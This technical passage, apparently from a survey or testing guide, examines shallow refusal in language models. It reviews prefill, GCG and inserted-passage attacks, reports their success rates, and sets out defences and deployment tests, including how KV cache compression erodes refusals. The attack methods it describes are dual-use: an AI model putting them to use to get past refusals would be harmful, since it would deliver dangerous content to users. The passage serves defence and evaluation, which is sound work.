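The first term teaches the model to recover. The second trains it on harmless instructions $x'$ with its own earlier answers $y'$, which discourages changes to its ordinary behaviour. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives a normal refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

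They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already safety-trained. The table includes GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to the end of a prompt.

| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
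| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's general quality fell slightly. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

GCG remained the most effective attack, possibly because the text it adds stays in the prompt throughout the reply and can keep hindering the model's recovery.

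### Longer harmful openings

The training examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this training deep alignment. When they supplied 500 tokens to a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way, it refused 47% to 61% of the time across four benchmarks, whereas the original model almost never refused in the same test.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race between the depth of the training and the depth of the attack. The figures also support a more favourable reading, because what the model had learned carried over about half the time to openings five times longer than any in its training.

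Recovery training reduced the success of attacks on the prompt more for Llama-2-7B-Chat than for Gemma-2-9B. Across four standard attacks on AdvBench requests, it cut the average success rate from 47% to 12% for Llama and from 76.5% to 62.5% for Gemma.

### Harmful text in the middle of a reply

Recovery training also assumes that the harmful text comes first. Lyu and colleagues, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trained models to recover from a harmful passage anywhere in a refusal. For each example, they tried the passage at 32 random positions and picked the one where the model was most inclined to continue it. Their score for a partial reply $\tau$ is

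$$\Phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\log\pi_\theta(h_{\text{next}}\mid\tau)-\max_{c}\frac{1}{|c|}\log\pi_\theta(c\mid\tau)$$

where $h_{\text{next}}$ is the next $n$ tokens of the harmful answer and $c$ is one of four stock refusal openings. If the harmful tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 and the best refusal opening has one of 0.05 per token, the score is $\ln(0.5/0.05)$, or about 2.3. The model then learns to produce the refusal from the highest-scoring position.

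The table compares this with training on harmful openings alone, for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both methods used 50-token harmful passages in training.

| Training | Inserted passage, 25 tokens | Inserted passage, 100 tokens | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

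Training on insertions gave much better protection against insertions and about the same against openings. The success rate for openings still tripled when their length increased from 25 to 100 tokens. The insertion-trained version of Gemma-2-9b-it was somewhat worse against openings at every length tested.

The method also cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%. The only comparison is with the original model, so recovery training on openings might have achieved much of the same reduction. Lyu and colleagues mixed harmless instructions into the training but report no results for general ability or over-refusal, so the method's effects on both are unknown.

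### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes changing the training objective to penalise the model more heavily the less likely it is to produce a recovery token after a harmful opening. The set $R$ of recovery tokens includes those that begin an apology. The penalty at position $t$ has strength $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\mu$ is the starting strength and $\gamma$ is a decay factor of at most 1.

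Once the harm is settled, and if training can set every probability freely, the best solution has a simple form. With $p_0$ as the base model's probability of a recovery token,

$$P^*(R)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{t-1}\right)$$

The penalty therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of recovering, which is odds of 1 to 99. Adding 5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^5$, about 148, and raises the chance to about 60%. If the penalty decays by 1% a token, the amount added at token 100 is $5\times0.99^{99}\approx1.85$, which multiplies the odds by about 6.4 and raises the chance to only 6%.

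Removing the decay would keep the chance at 60% throughout, but the model would have to move further from the base model. In this example, the KL divergence is about 2.1 at each position without decay, compared with 0.06 at token 100 with decay. Young treats this as a trade-off between deep safety and preserving the model's abilities.

A starting chance of 1% may be too high for the middle of a sentence. If the real figure were one in a million, a shift of 5 would raise it to only 0.015%, and reaching 60% would take a shift of about 14. Young acknowledges that the penalty could become impractically large. Another difficulty is that Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which also begins many sentences that aren't refusals, so a model could reduce the penalty without becoming safer.

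The proposal is theoretical, and Young reports no experiments. It is mainly useful for explaining why recovery examples work and why training that concentrates on the start of a reply may give little protection later.

### Correcting predictions that still favour the base model

Another approach is to find where safety training has changed the model too little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most of the common ones are punctuation, formatting and ordinary words.

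They first tried correcting these predictions while the model was writing, by lowering each token's score at every position in proportion to how strongly the base model preferred it. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefill attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, but it requires running the base model alongside the aligned one.

To avoid that expense, they trained the correction into the weights. The model learns from a teacher whose scores are

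$$z_{\text{teacher}}=1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}}-0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

which exaggerates the existing difference between the aligned and base models. If a token scores 2 in the aligned model and 7 in the base model, the teacher gives it 1. A second term penalises the squared scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most. This pulls those scores towards zero, so it directly suppresses a token only if its score was positive.

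| Model | Prefill success before | Prefill success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.2 points. None of those tests measures over-refusal, an important omission because the method makes an aligned model differ even more from its base model.

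Attack success could also fall because the model has started to write nonsense. For Qwen-3, the team checked for this in part by sorting replies to 384 harmful requests. Before training, 15 replies were safe, and 9 of those explicitly reasoned about safety. After training, 321 were safe and 196 of those did, so at least those 196 were considered responses rather than nonsense.

It is not clear that this method improves on recovery examples. Bach and colleagues compared the two on only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where prefills succeeded 0.5% of the time with their method and 0.8% of the time with recovery examples.

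### Checking the reply while the model writes it

The remedies above change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues instead use information about the reply that is already present inside the model. Chat software marks the start of each reply with a few tokens called the assistant header. In training, refusals nearly always come straight after this header, and the team found that inserting it again partway through a harmful answer often made the model refuse.

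In the first version of the defence, the software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It inserts the header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

The second version feeds the model's activations at the inserted header to a linear classifier, or probe, which estimates whether the reply is harmful. The team trained the probe on about 600,000 examples, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless replies. It was over 99.5% accurate on held-out examples. A probe on the last token the model had written did less well, so inserting the header seems to concentrate information that is otherwise harder to read.

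The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. It includes Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian 3.3, two separate models that screen text for harm. The last column covers the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Defence | Refusal with 500 harmful tokens supplied | Success of four prompt attacks, average | False alarms or refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 62.5% | 12.8% |
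| Header, reading the model's reply | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Header, with probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 0.5% | 8.6% |

The XSTest figures in the last four rows count only false alarms from the check, not the model's own refusals, which still occur. Zhang and colleagues say they measured recovery training's over-refusal as an increase over the original model, so its 12.8% may not be directly comparable with the 14.0% above it.

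The probe's near-perfect result after a prefill may be too favourable. A fine-tuned GPT model wrote both the probe's harmful training examples and the harmful openings in the test, so the probe could partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The prompt attacks are a better check because Gemma wrote those replies itself, and the probe still stopped nearly all of them. Granite Guardian did slightly better than the probe on four of the five models tested with these attacks.

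The probe's clearest advantage is speed. Each check took about 25 milliseconds however long the reply was, while a separate screening model took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token reply.

Reading the model's own reply was much less effective on weakly aligned models. Prompt attacks still succeeded 60% of the time on Ministral-8B, compared with 2% with the probe. The probe needs access to activations, so the team could test only the reply-reading version on Claude Sonnet 4, where it raised refusal to at least 90% at every depth tested.

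Both versions can let some harmful text through before the next check. They also depend on whoever runs the model to include the check, and a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

A model that assesses a request before answering has more tokens to detect harm. *SAVeR²* is the reasoning-based method whose effect on the model's predictions persisted through the reply. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on worked assessments, then uses reinforcement learning with four rewards: for assessing safety explicitly, avoiding harmful content in both the reasoning and the answer, keeping the two consistent, and offering something useful.

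The paper calls these rewards verifiable, although another language model assigns them using written guidelines. A mistake by that model would therefore become part of the training signal.

The method also tries to prevent safety training from damaging the model's reasoning. When the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, it removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

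For instance, if $g_s=(2,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,1)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(2,0)$, which no longer works against reasoning, at least for a small enough step.

*SAVeR²* reports better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods, with no loss of general reasoning ability. It tests models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, by far the widest range among the training methods here. The protection may still depend on the model's reasoning, since gpt-oss became much easier to attack when testers skipped the reasoning stage.

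*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) adapts preference training to the same kind of reply. It weights the reasoning and the final answer separately in the loss, so training can focus on whichever part is more problematic.

### Moving the decision into the open

*ShallowDefend* accepts that a short stretch of text can determine the rest of a reply, and trains models to write their safety decision in that stretch. In the simpler version of the training, a rule rewards the model for deciding to refuse in conversations built from harmful requests and for deciding to comply in harmless ones.

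The tests spread harmful requests over several turns of conversation. These are the results for the version with the rule-based reward.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five benchmarks | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, human-written attacks | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
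| Harmless XSB requests refused | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

General ability hardly changed, and the paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest. That is hard to accept because both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, a second over-refusal test. When another model was used to judge safety, the refusal rates were lower, but still 50.0% for Llama and 42.6% for Qwen.

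The human-written attacks are also a warning about the averages. They still succeeded about 41% of the time against Llama and 25% against Qwen.

An explicit decision is easier to train and inspect than an implicit one, but an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply could fill in the decision to comply. The method is therefore better suited to services that control the whole reply than to open-weight models.

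### Working on activations or pretraining

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie et al., 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a method that addresses both meanings of depth. During fine-tuning, it randomly erases the refusal direction at different layers and token positions, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that signal in any one place. The paper reports that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across four families of open-weight models.

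Developers can also start safety training earlier, during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful text from the pretraining data, rewrote some of it in a safer context and added examples of refusal. Attack success on standard safety benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

Pretraining is a promising place to intervene because the other remedies work against tendencies the base model already has. In Young's formula, a base model that is more likely to recover needs a smaller shift to reach the same result. Intervening in pretraining would also complicate measurement. If the base model already stopped after a harmful opening, an aligned version could do the same with almost no KL divergence between them, and the usual KL curve would make its safety look shallow.

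### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Even a model that recovers well can lose that ability in later training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions for 50 steps, and its refusal rate dropped from 90% to 10% when 100 harmful tokens were supplied. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training made Llama-2-7B-Chat more resistant to damage from later fine-tuning, but they measured how often the model answered harmful requests, and a model could keep its ordinary refusals while losing its ability to recover.

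The probe did better, with a refusal rate above 99% at the same depth after 1,000 steps. It was less reliable against attacks on the prompt. After 200 steps of harmless fine-tuning, one automated attack succeeded against Gemma 42% of the time despite the probe.

Qi and colleagues prevented most of the damage from harmful fine-tuning by limiting change in the first few tokens. Their loss is

$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

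This loss has the same gradient as ordinary SFT, multiplied at each position by a weight that shrinks as the new model gives the training token a higher probability than the original model did. A larger $\beta_t$ makes the weight shrink faster. The team set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 at $\beta_t=2$ and 0.89 at $\beta_t=0.1$. By then, training has almost stopped changing the model's predictions for tokens two to five, but it continues to change those for later tokens.

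This loss also worked against two less direct attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training the model to present itself as completely obedient led to harmful answers 79.5% of the time with ordinary SFT and 8.1% with this loss. When the training data hid the harmful behaviour behind a trigger phrase, the rates with the trigger present were 90.9% with ordinary SFT and 10.9% with this loss.

The constraint usually had little effect on useful learning. On dialogue summaries and database queries, Llama and Gemma both scored within two points of their results with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it, but Gemma's didn't fall.

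This remedy preserves shallow safety without making it deeper. It is useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because the company chooses the loss, but anyone who has the weights can choose a different loss. The limit is weak after the fifth token, so the remedy also needs testing with harmful training data that leave the opening of the reply unchanged.

### How demanding were the tests?

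A defence can look strong if it is tested only against attacks that weren't designed to beat it. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get around it. GCG tailors its text to a particular model, but in its usual form it still tries to produce a compliant opening, which recovery training prepares a model to handle.

| Remedy | Largest model tested | Closest to an adapted attack | Over-refusal |
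|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | 9 billion parameters | Longer openings and inserted passages, in later studies | Higher in some models |
| Recovery from insertions | 9 billion | Passages twice as long as in training | No results |
| Recovery penalty | None | None | No results |
| Correcting base-favoured tokens | 8 billion | GCG and longer prefills | No results |
| Header and probe | About 120 billion with the probe, and Claude Sonnet 4 without it | Standard attacks that don't target the check | Few false alarms from the probe |
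| *SAVeR²* | 671 billion | Existing safety benchmarks | Lower than earlier methods |
| *ShallowDefend* | 8 billion | Human-written attacks over several turns | Much higher |

Recovery examples have been independently tested the most, and each harder test exposed a weakness. The newer remedies haven't had comparable tests, so their very low attack success rates probably overstate how well they would protect against a determined attacker. A comparable test of the probe would use harmful replies designed to produce activations that it classifies as harmless.

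## How should a team test a system it deploys?

A team should work out who can influence a reply after it has begun, measure refusal at several points in the reply, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the software that runs it changes. Sending harmful requests and counting refusals isn't enough, because that tests only how replies begin.

Official guidance covers testing in general but doesn't appear to include a test of token depth. The most practical guide for companies is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes refusal testing, but its advice on automatic scoring still applies. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated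 Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft written partly for companies that deploy models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step process. They state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A company that deploys someone else's model can follow the same steps and include depth tests in its evidence.

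### List who can influence a reply

The AI Security Institute suggests that a team name the people its safeguards should stop and state any assumptions about them. To test token depth, the team should start this list with anyone who can write part of the model's reply.

Some interfaces let a caller supply the opening of a reply, and some chat products let a user edit an answer and ask the model to continue. The company's own software may also supply the opening, for example by starting every reply with an opening bracket to get data in a fixed format. The model then never generates the first token of a reply, so the team should run its ordinary refusal test with that bracket in place.

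Many interfaces also take the whole conversation from the caller with each request, so the caller can insert replies the model never wrote. The company can prevent this by storing the model's replies on its own server and ignoring the caller's version.

Anyone with fine-tuning access, including the company's own engineers and customers of a fine-tuning service, can change refusal at every depth, even by accident. Whoever runs the weights has the most control, because they choose the opening of the response, the sampling settings and the filters. Only staff and intruders have that control if the company keeps the model on its own servers, but every customer has it if the company ships the weights to them.

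### Match the tests to the access

The team's own access determines which tests it can run and how much it can conclude from them.

| Team's access | Tests it can run | What the results can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and base model | Ordinary refusal, refusal by depth, repeated sampling, per-token KL divergence and tests inside the network | How often the model refuses at each depth, and how much training after pretraining contributes |
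| Weights only | The same tests, without the base-model comparison | How often the model refuses at each depth, but not how much training contributes |
| API that accepts prefills | Ordinary refusal, refusal by depth and repeated sampling | How the provider's service behaves at each depth, including any filters the team can't switch off |
| API without prefills | Ordinary refusal, repeated sampling and long conversations | How often the service refuses in normal use, but not its token depth |

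A team with only the last kind of access should ask the provider for prefill results and record that it is relying on them.

A team that has fine-tuned an aligned model should compare the result with the base model, to see how much safety training still matters at a given depth, and with the original aligned model, to see what the fine-tuning changed.

### Start with ordinary refusal, then test by depth

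The first test uses harmful requests without supplying the opening of the model's answer. An established set such as HEx-PHI or StrongREJECT makes the results easier to compare with published ones, and the team should add requests specific to its product. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. The system prompt, sampling settings and serving software should match what customers will use.

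To measure depth, the team can repeat the prefill test of Zhang and colleagues, which supplies the first $d$ tokens of a harmful answer. The team should fix the depths in advance, for instance at 0, 5, 25, 100 and 500 tokens, so that it can't later report only the favourable ones. It should let the model write a reply of normal length, so that the test also counts refusals that come late in the reply. Writing new harmful answers is itself risky, so the team should use existing evaluation material where possible. It should also restrict access to the outputs.

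If the base model is available, it should get the same openings. The effect of training at depth $d$ is then

$$E(d)=R_{\text{aligned}}(d)-R_{\text{base}}(d)$$

where $R(d)$ is the share of requests the model refuses. Suppose that, at 25 tokens, the aligned model refuses 60% of 200 requests and the base model refuses 10%. The effect is 50 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points if the two sets of results are independent. If the rates at 100 tokens are 12% and 10%, the effect is 2 points with a margin of about 6, so the team has no good evidence that training still makes a difference there.

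The test also needs a control that pairs harmless requests with the beginnings of harmless answers. A model that stops whenever someone else has written the start of its answer would look very safe on the harmful requests but be of little use.

Per-token KL divergence can supplement these results but not replace them. For a fine-tuned model, the most useful comparison is with the aligned model it started from, because this comparison shows the token positions where fine-tuning changed the predictions.

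### Send each request more than once

A single reply can give the wrong impression of how a model handles a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. (Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token.) A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew replies with different labels.

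For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures, and ten when combining results across temperatures.

Those numbers are enough to find a model's usual response, but not its rare failures. If a model refuses a prompt nine times in ten and gives a harmful answer otherwise, three samples would miss the failure 73% of the time. The team should therefore choose the number of samples based on how many times a determined user could try the prompt.

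### Test the model and the full system separately

The team should run these tests on the bare model and then on the whole product, with its system prompt and filters. Testing the bare model shows what protection remains if someone gets round the filters, and testing the product shows what a customer would receive. The AI Security Institute likewise suggests testing safeguards together and individually, and IMDA's guide describes removing one component at a time to see what changes.

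A team should test the model and filter together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can be misleading. If the bare model gives harmful answers half the time after a supplied opening, and the filter missed 10% of harmful text in its own tests, multiplying suggests that 5% of attempts will succeed. The actual rate could be much higher if the filter was tested on obvious material but the model's harmful answers are careful technical prose, which the filter may miss far more often.

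Zhang and colleagues point out that a separate screening model may flag a reply only after the user has received it. The team should therefore record both whether the system stopped the reply and how much harmful text reached the user before it did.

### What a clean result can establish

If a system's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

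$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails on none of the 330 prompts in HEx-PHI, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.9%. The last column of the table shows what a failure rate at that bound would mean for someone who can try 100 times.

| Prompts tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of at least one failure in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
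| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 330 | 0.9% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A model that gets a perfect score on 330 prompts could still have a 60% chance of giving a persistent user a harmful answer. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent tries is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker can search for wording that the test's designers missed.

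The last column also assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but real failures tend to cluster. In Larsen's study, 89.3% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every request fails 1% of the time, or that one request in 100 always fails and the rest never do. In the second case, trying a randomly chosen request 100 times would produce a failure only 1% of the time, but someone who tried different requests would soon find the one that fails.

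Twenty replies to the same prompt provide less information than single replies to 20 different prompts. The team should report a failure rate for each prompt and, when it calculates margins of error, allow for the fact that some replies share a prompt. In a February 2026 report, NIST found that generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty, often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

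A team should also fix the number of attempts before testing starts, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend. Otherwise the team can stop while the results look good. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Check the scoring

Phrase matching takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it can mark safe replies as unsafe and unsafe replies as safe. Another language model can judge what a reply means, although IMDA warns that its verdicts can vary between runs and that it may score longer replies higher.

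Two reasonable judges can also disagree. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, which corrects for chance agreement. On the same Llama replies, 32% of prompts received more than one label from one judge, compared with 27.3% from the other.

Small scoring errors matter when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, a perfectly safe system will appear to fail about six or seven times in 330 tests. If the judge instead misses a fifth of harmful replies, the upper bound on the failure rate after 330 tests with no recorded failures rises from 0.9% to about 1.1%.

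NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. A random sample would include few rare failures. For example, if ten of 1,000 replies are harmful, a random 100 will contain about one. Human reviewers should therefore also read every reply the automatic judge flagged and every reply on which two judges disagreed.

### Measure over-refusal too

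A system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends reporting both how well safeguards perform and how often they wrongly flag harmless prompts.

Teams often use XSTest to test for over-refusal, but one test may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues ran the screening model Llama Guard 4 on Gemma-2-9B's replies, it flagged the replies to only 1.3% of the harmless XSTest requests but to 13.2% of the questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A team building an educational product would have missed a serious problem if it had used only XSTest.

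IMDA notes that a specialised product may be right to refuse some harmless requests that are off topic. For example, a bank's assistant doesn't need to answer questions about killing a computer process. The team should therefore collect legitimate requests from its own customers and count how many the system refuses.

### Do not treat an internal measurement as a pass mark

A team with the weights may find a layer that separates harmful from harmless requests very clearly, but that does not show that the model will refuse the harmful ones. Frank (2026) therefore concludes in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that a classifier's accuracy isn't diagnostic on its own.

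*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit combining behavioural and internal tests, reports that both too little and too much separation between safe and harmful content made models less robust. Teams also have no agreed set of layers to check, because the published upper boundaries of "safety layers" did not reproduce. Internal measurements are more useful for investigating a failure after a behavioural test has found it.

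### Retest after fine-tuning or a model update

The team should repeat the tests after any change to the weights, system prompt, filters or serving software. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, at the start of a reply or later on.

Inspecting a model's weights after fine-tuning can't replace testing its behaviour again. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* examined five models whose weights had been edited to suppress refusal or shorten replies. Later fine-tuning could substantially reverse the change in behaviour when the training data contradicted it, even though the edit stayed almost intact. The paper suggests that the models had developed other internal routes around the edit.

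A team can test a change by running the same requests before and after it and counting those whose result differs. If the change made no overall difference, each of those requests would be equally likely to get better or worse. Five new failures with no improvements would then have a probability of $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so they are reasonable evidence of harm. Two new failures with no improvements would have a probability of 25%, so they are weak evidence, though the team should still read both replies.

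These comparisons only work if the team records the exact versions of the model, prompts, judge and filters. A provider may update the model behind an API, so a team without the weights should also run a small set of tests on a schedule.

### Refusals lost through cache compression

A model can stop refusing even though its weights haven't changed. As it writes a reply, it stores numbers called keys and values for all the earlier tokens, which self-attention uses at each later step. In long conversations, this key-value (KV) cache can take up most of the memory, so many services quantise it, storing each number in fewer bits.

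Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how KV cache quantisation affects refusal in 11 models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their five test sets contained 1,894 prompts, not all of them harmful. The main measure was the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance after quantisation.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. An operator who monitored only perplexity would probably have missed the loss. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so an operator would have caught the problem with an ordinary quality check. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 4 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost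 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

Most of these results come from simulated quantisation, but the researchers also tested vLLM, a widely used serving program, with its 8-bit floating-point (FP8) cache. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals in one FP8 format and 7.1% in a more precise one. This is the most worrying result for a deploying company, because the FP8 cache is a standard setting that few engineers would think of as a safety decision.

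Heavy compression can also increase over-refusal and leave a model much less able to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe ones it had previously refused.

### The 20-prompt diagnostic

Xu and colleagues also developed a procedure for choosing a remedy. It first quantises one layer's cache at a time, using at least 50 prompts, to find the layer where compression removes the most refusals. It then counts how many other layers are sensitive.

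The next test uses 20 prompts to find out why that layer is sensitive. In the simplest kind of quantisation, all the channels (the dimensions of the key and value vectors) share one scale. With 3 bits, that scale has seven steps, so if the largest channel covers a range of 70, each step is 10. A channel that covers a range of only 5 then loses nearly all its detail. If it had its own scale, each step would be about 0.7.

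The diagnostic compares the refusals lost with a shared scale, $F_{\text{shared}}$, and with a separate scale for each channel, $F_{\text{separate}}$:

$$\mathrm{PCR}=1-\frac{F_{\text{separate}}}{F_{\text{shared}}}$$

Per-channel reduction (PCR) is the share of lost refusals that return when each channel has its own scale. If eight refusals disappear with a shared scale and two with separate scales, PCR is 0.75. A high PCR suggests that finer scales will protect refusal, while a low one suggests keeping the most sensitive layers at full precision. Some models need both fixes.

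The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. The chosen remedies recovered between 52.0% and 97.8% of the lost refusals in the eight models with substantial losses. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen-2.5-7B's cache at full precision cut its refusal loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Finer scales cut Mistral-7B's refusal loss only from 15.2% to 7.3%.

Twenty prompts can be too few. Quantising Gemma-2-9B's most sensitive layer removed 5.4% of refusals, or about one in 20, so the ratio could depend on a single reply. Xu and colleagues recommend more prompts in such cases. Their general rule for choosing a remedy also has exceptions. For Yi-1.5-9B, with a PCR of 50%, the rule calls for full precision in the most sensitive layer and finer scales elsewhere, but they report using only finer scales. A team should use the diagnostic to choose which remedy to try first, then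 repeat the refusal tests.

The most sensitive layer was the first in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 31 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B. Damage there disrupts refusal most, but as in the layer-removal experiments, the decision to refuse may happen elsewhere. A related abstract, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attributes the differences between models to post-training rather than architecture. If that is right, fine-tuning could change how much compression a model tolerates, so a team should test the exact weights and cache format it plans to deploy together.

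The study always used each model's most likely next token, which removes most random variation. A team that tests at a higher temperature should also run the uncompressed model twice with the same settings and count how many refusals change. Only losses beyond that number are evidence that compression caused damage. The study also didn't supply harmful openings, so the team should repeat the depth test with the compressed cache.

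### An illustrative case

A company that sells laboratory supplies, for example, might run a customer assistant on its own servers. It has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on past support conversations, and it has both the base model and the original aligned version. Customers send the full conversation with each request, including the assistant's earlier replies, and can ask the model to continue its last reply. The company filters both requests and replies and uses an FP8 cache.

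All the results below are invented. The harmful tests use 330 requests.

| Test | Illustrative result | Safeguard it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal, bare model | Failures rise from 0 before fine-tuning to 2 after it | Read both replies and keep the requests in future tests |
| Refusal after 25 harmful tokens, bare model | Original 35%, fine-tuned 12%, base 10% | Add recovery examples to the fine-tuning data and stop customers supplying the model's replies |
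| Twenty samples per request, bare model | 14 requests fail at least once | Limit repeated attempts and review accounts that make them |
| FP8 cache | 7% of refusals lost, against 1% when the team reruns the uncompressed model | Use a more precise cache until a remedy passes the tests |
| Full system after 25 harmful tokens | 3% of replies deliver a complete harmful answer, and others show up to 150 tokens before the filter stops them | Check shorter blocks of text before releasing them |
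| Legitimate customer questions | Refusals rise from 2% to 11% when the filters are on | Adjust the filters' treatment of chemical names |

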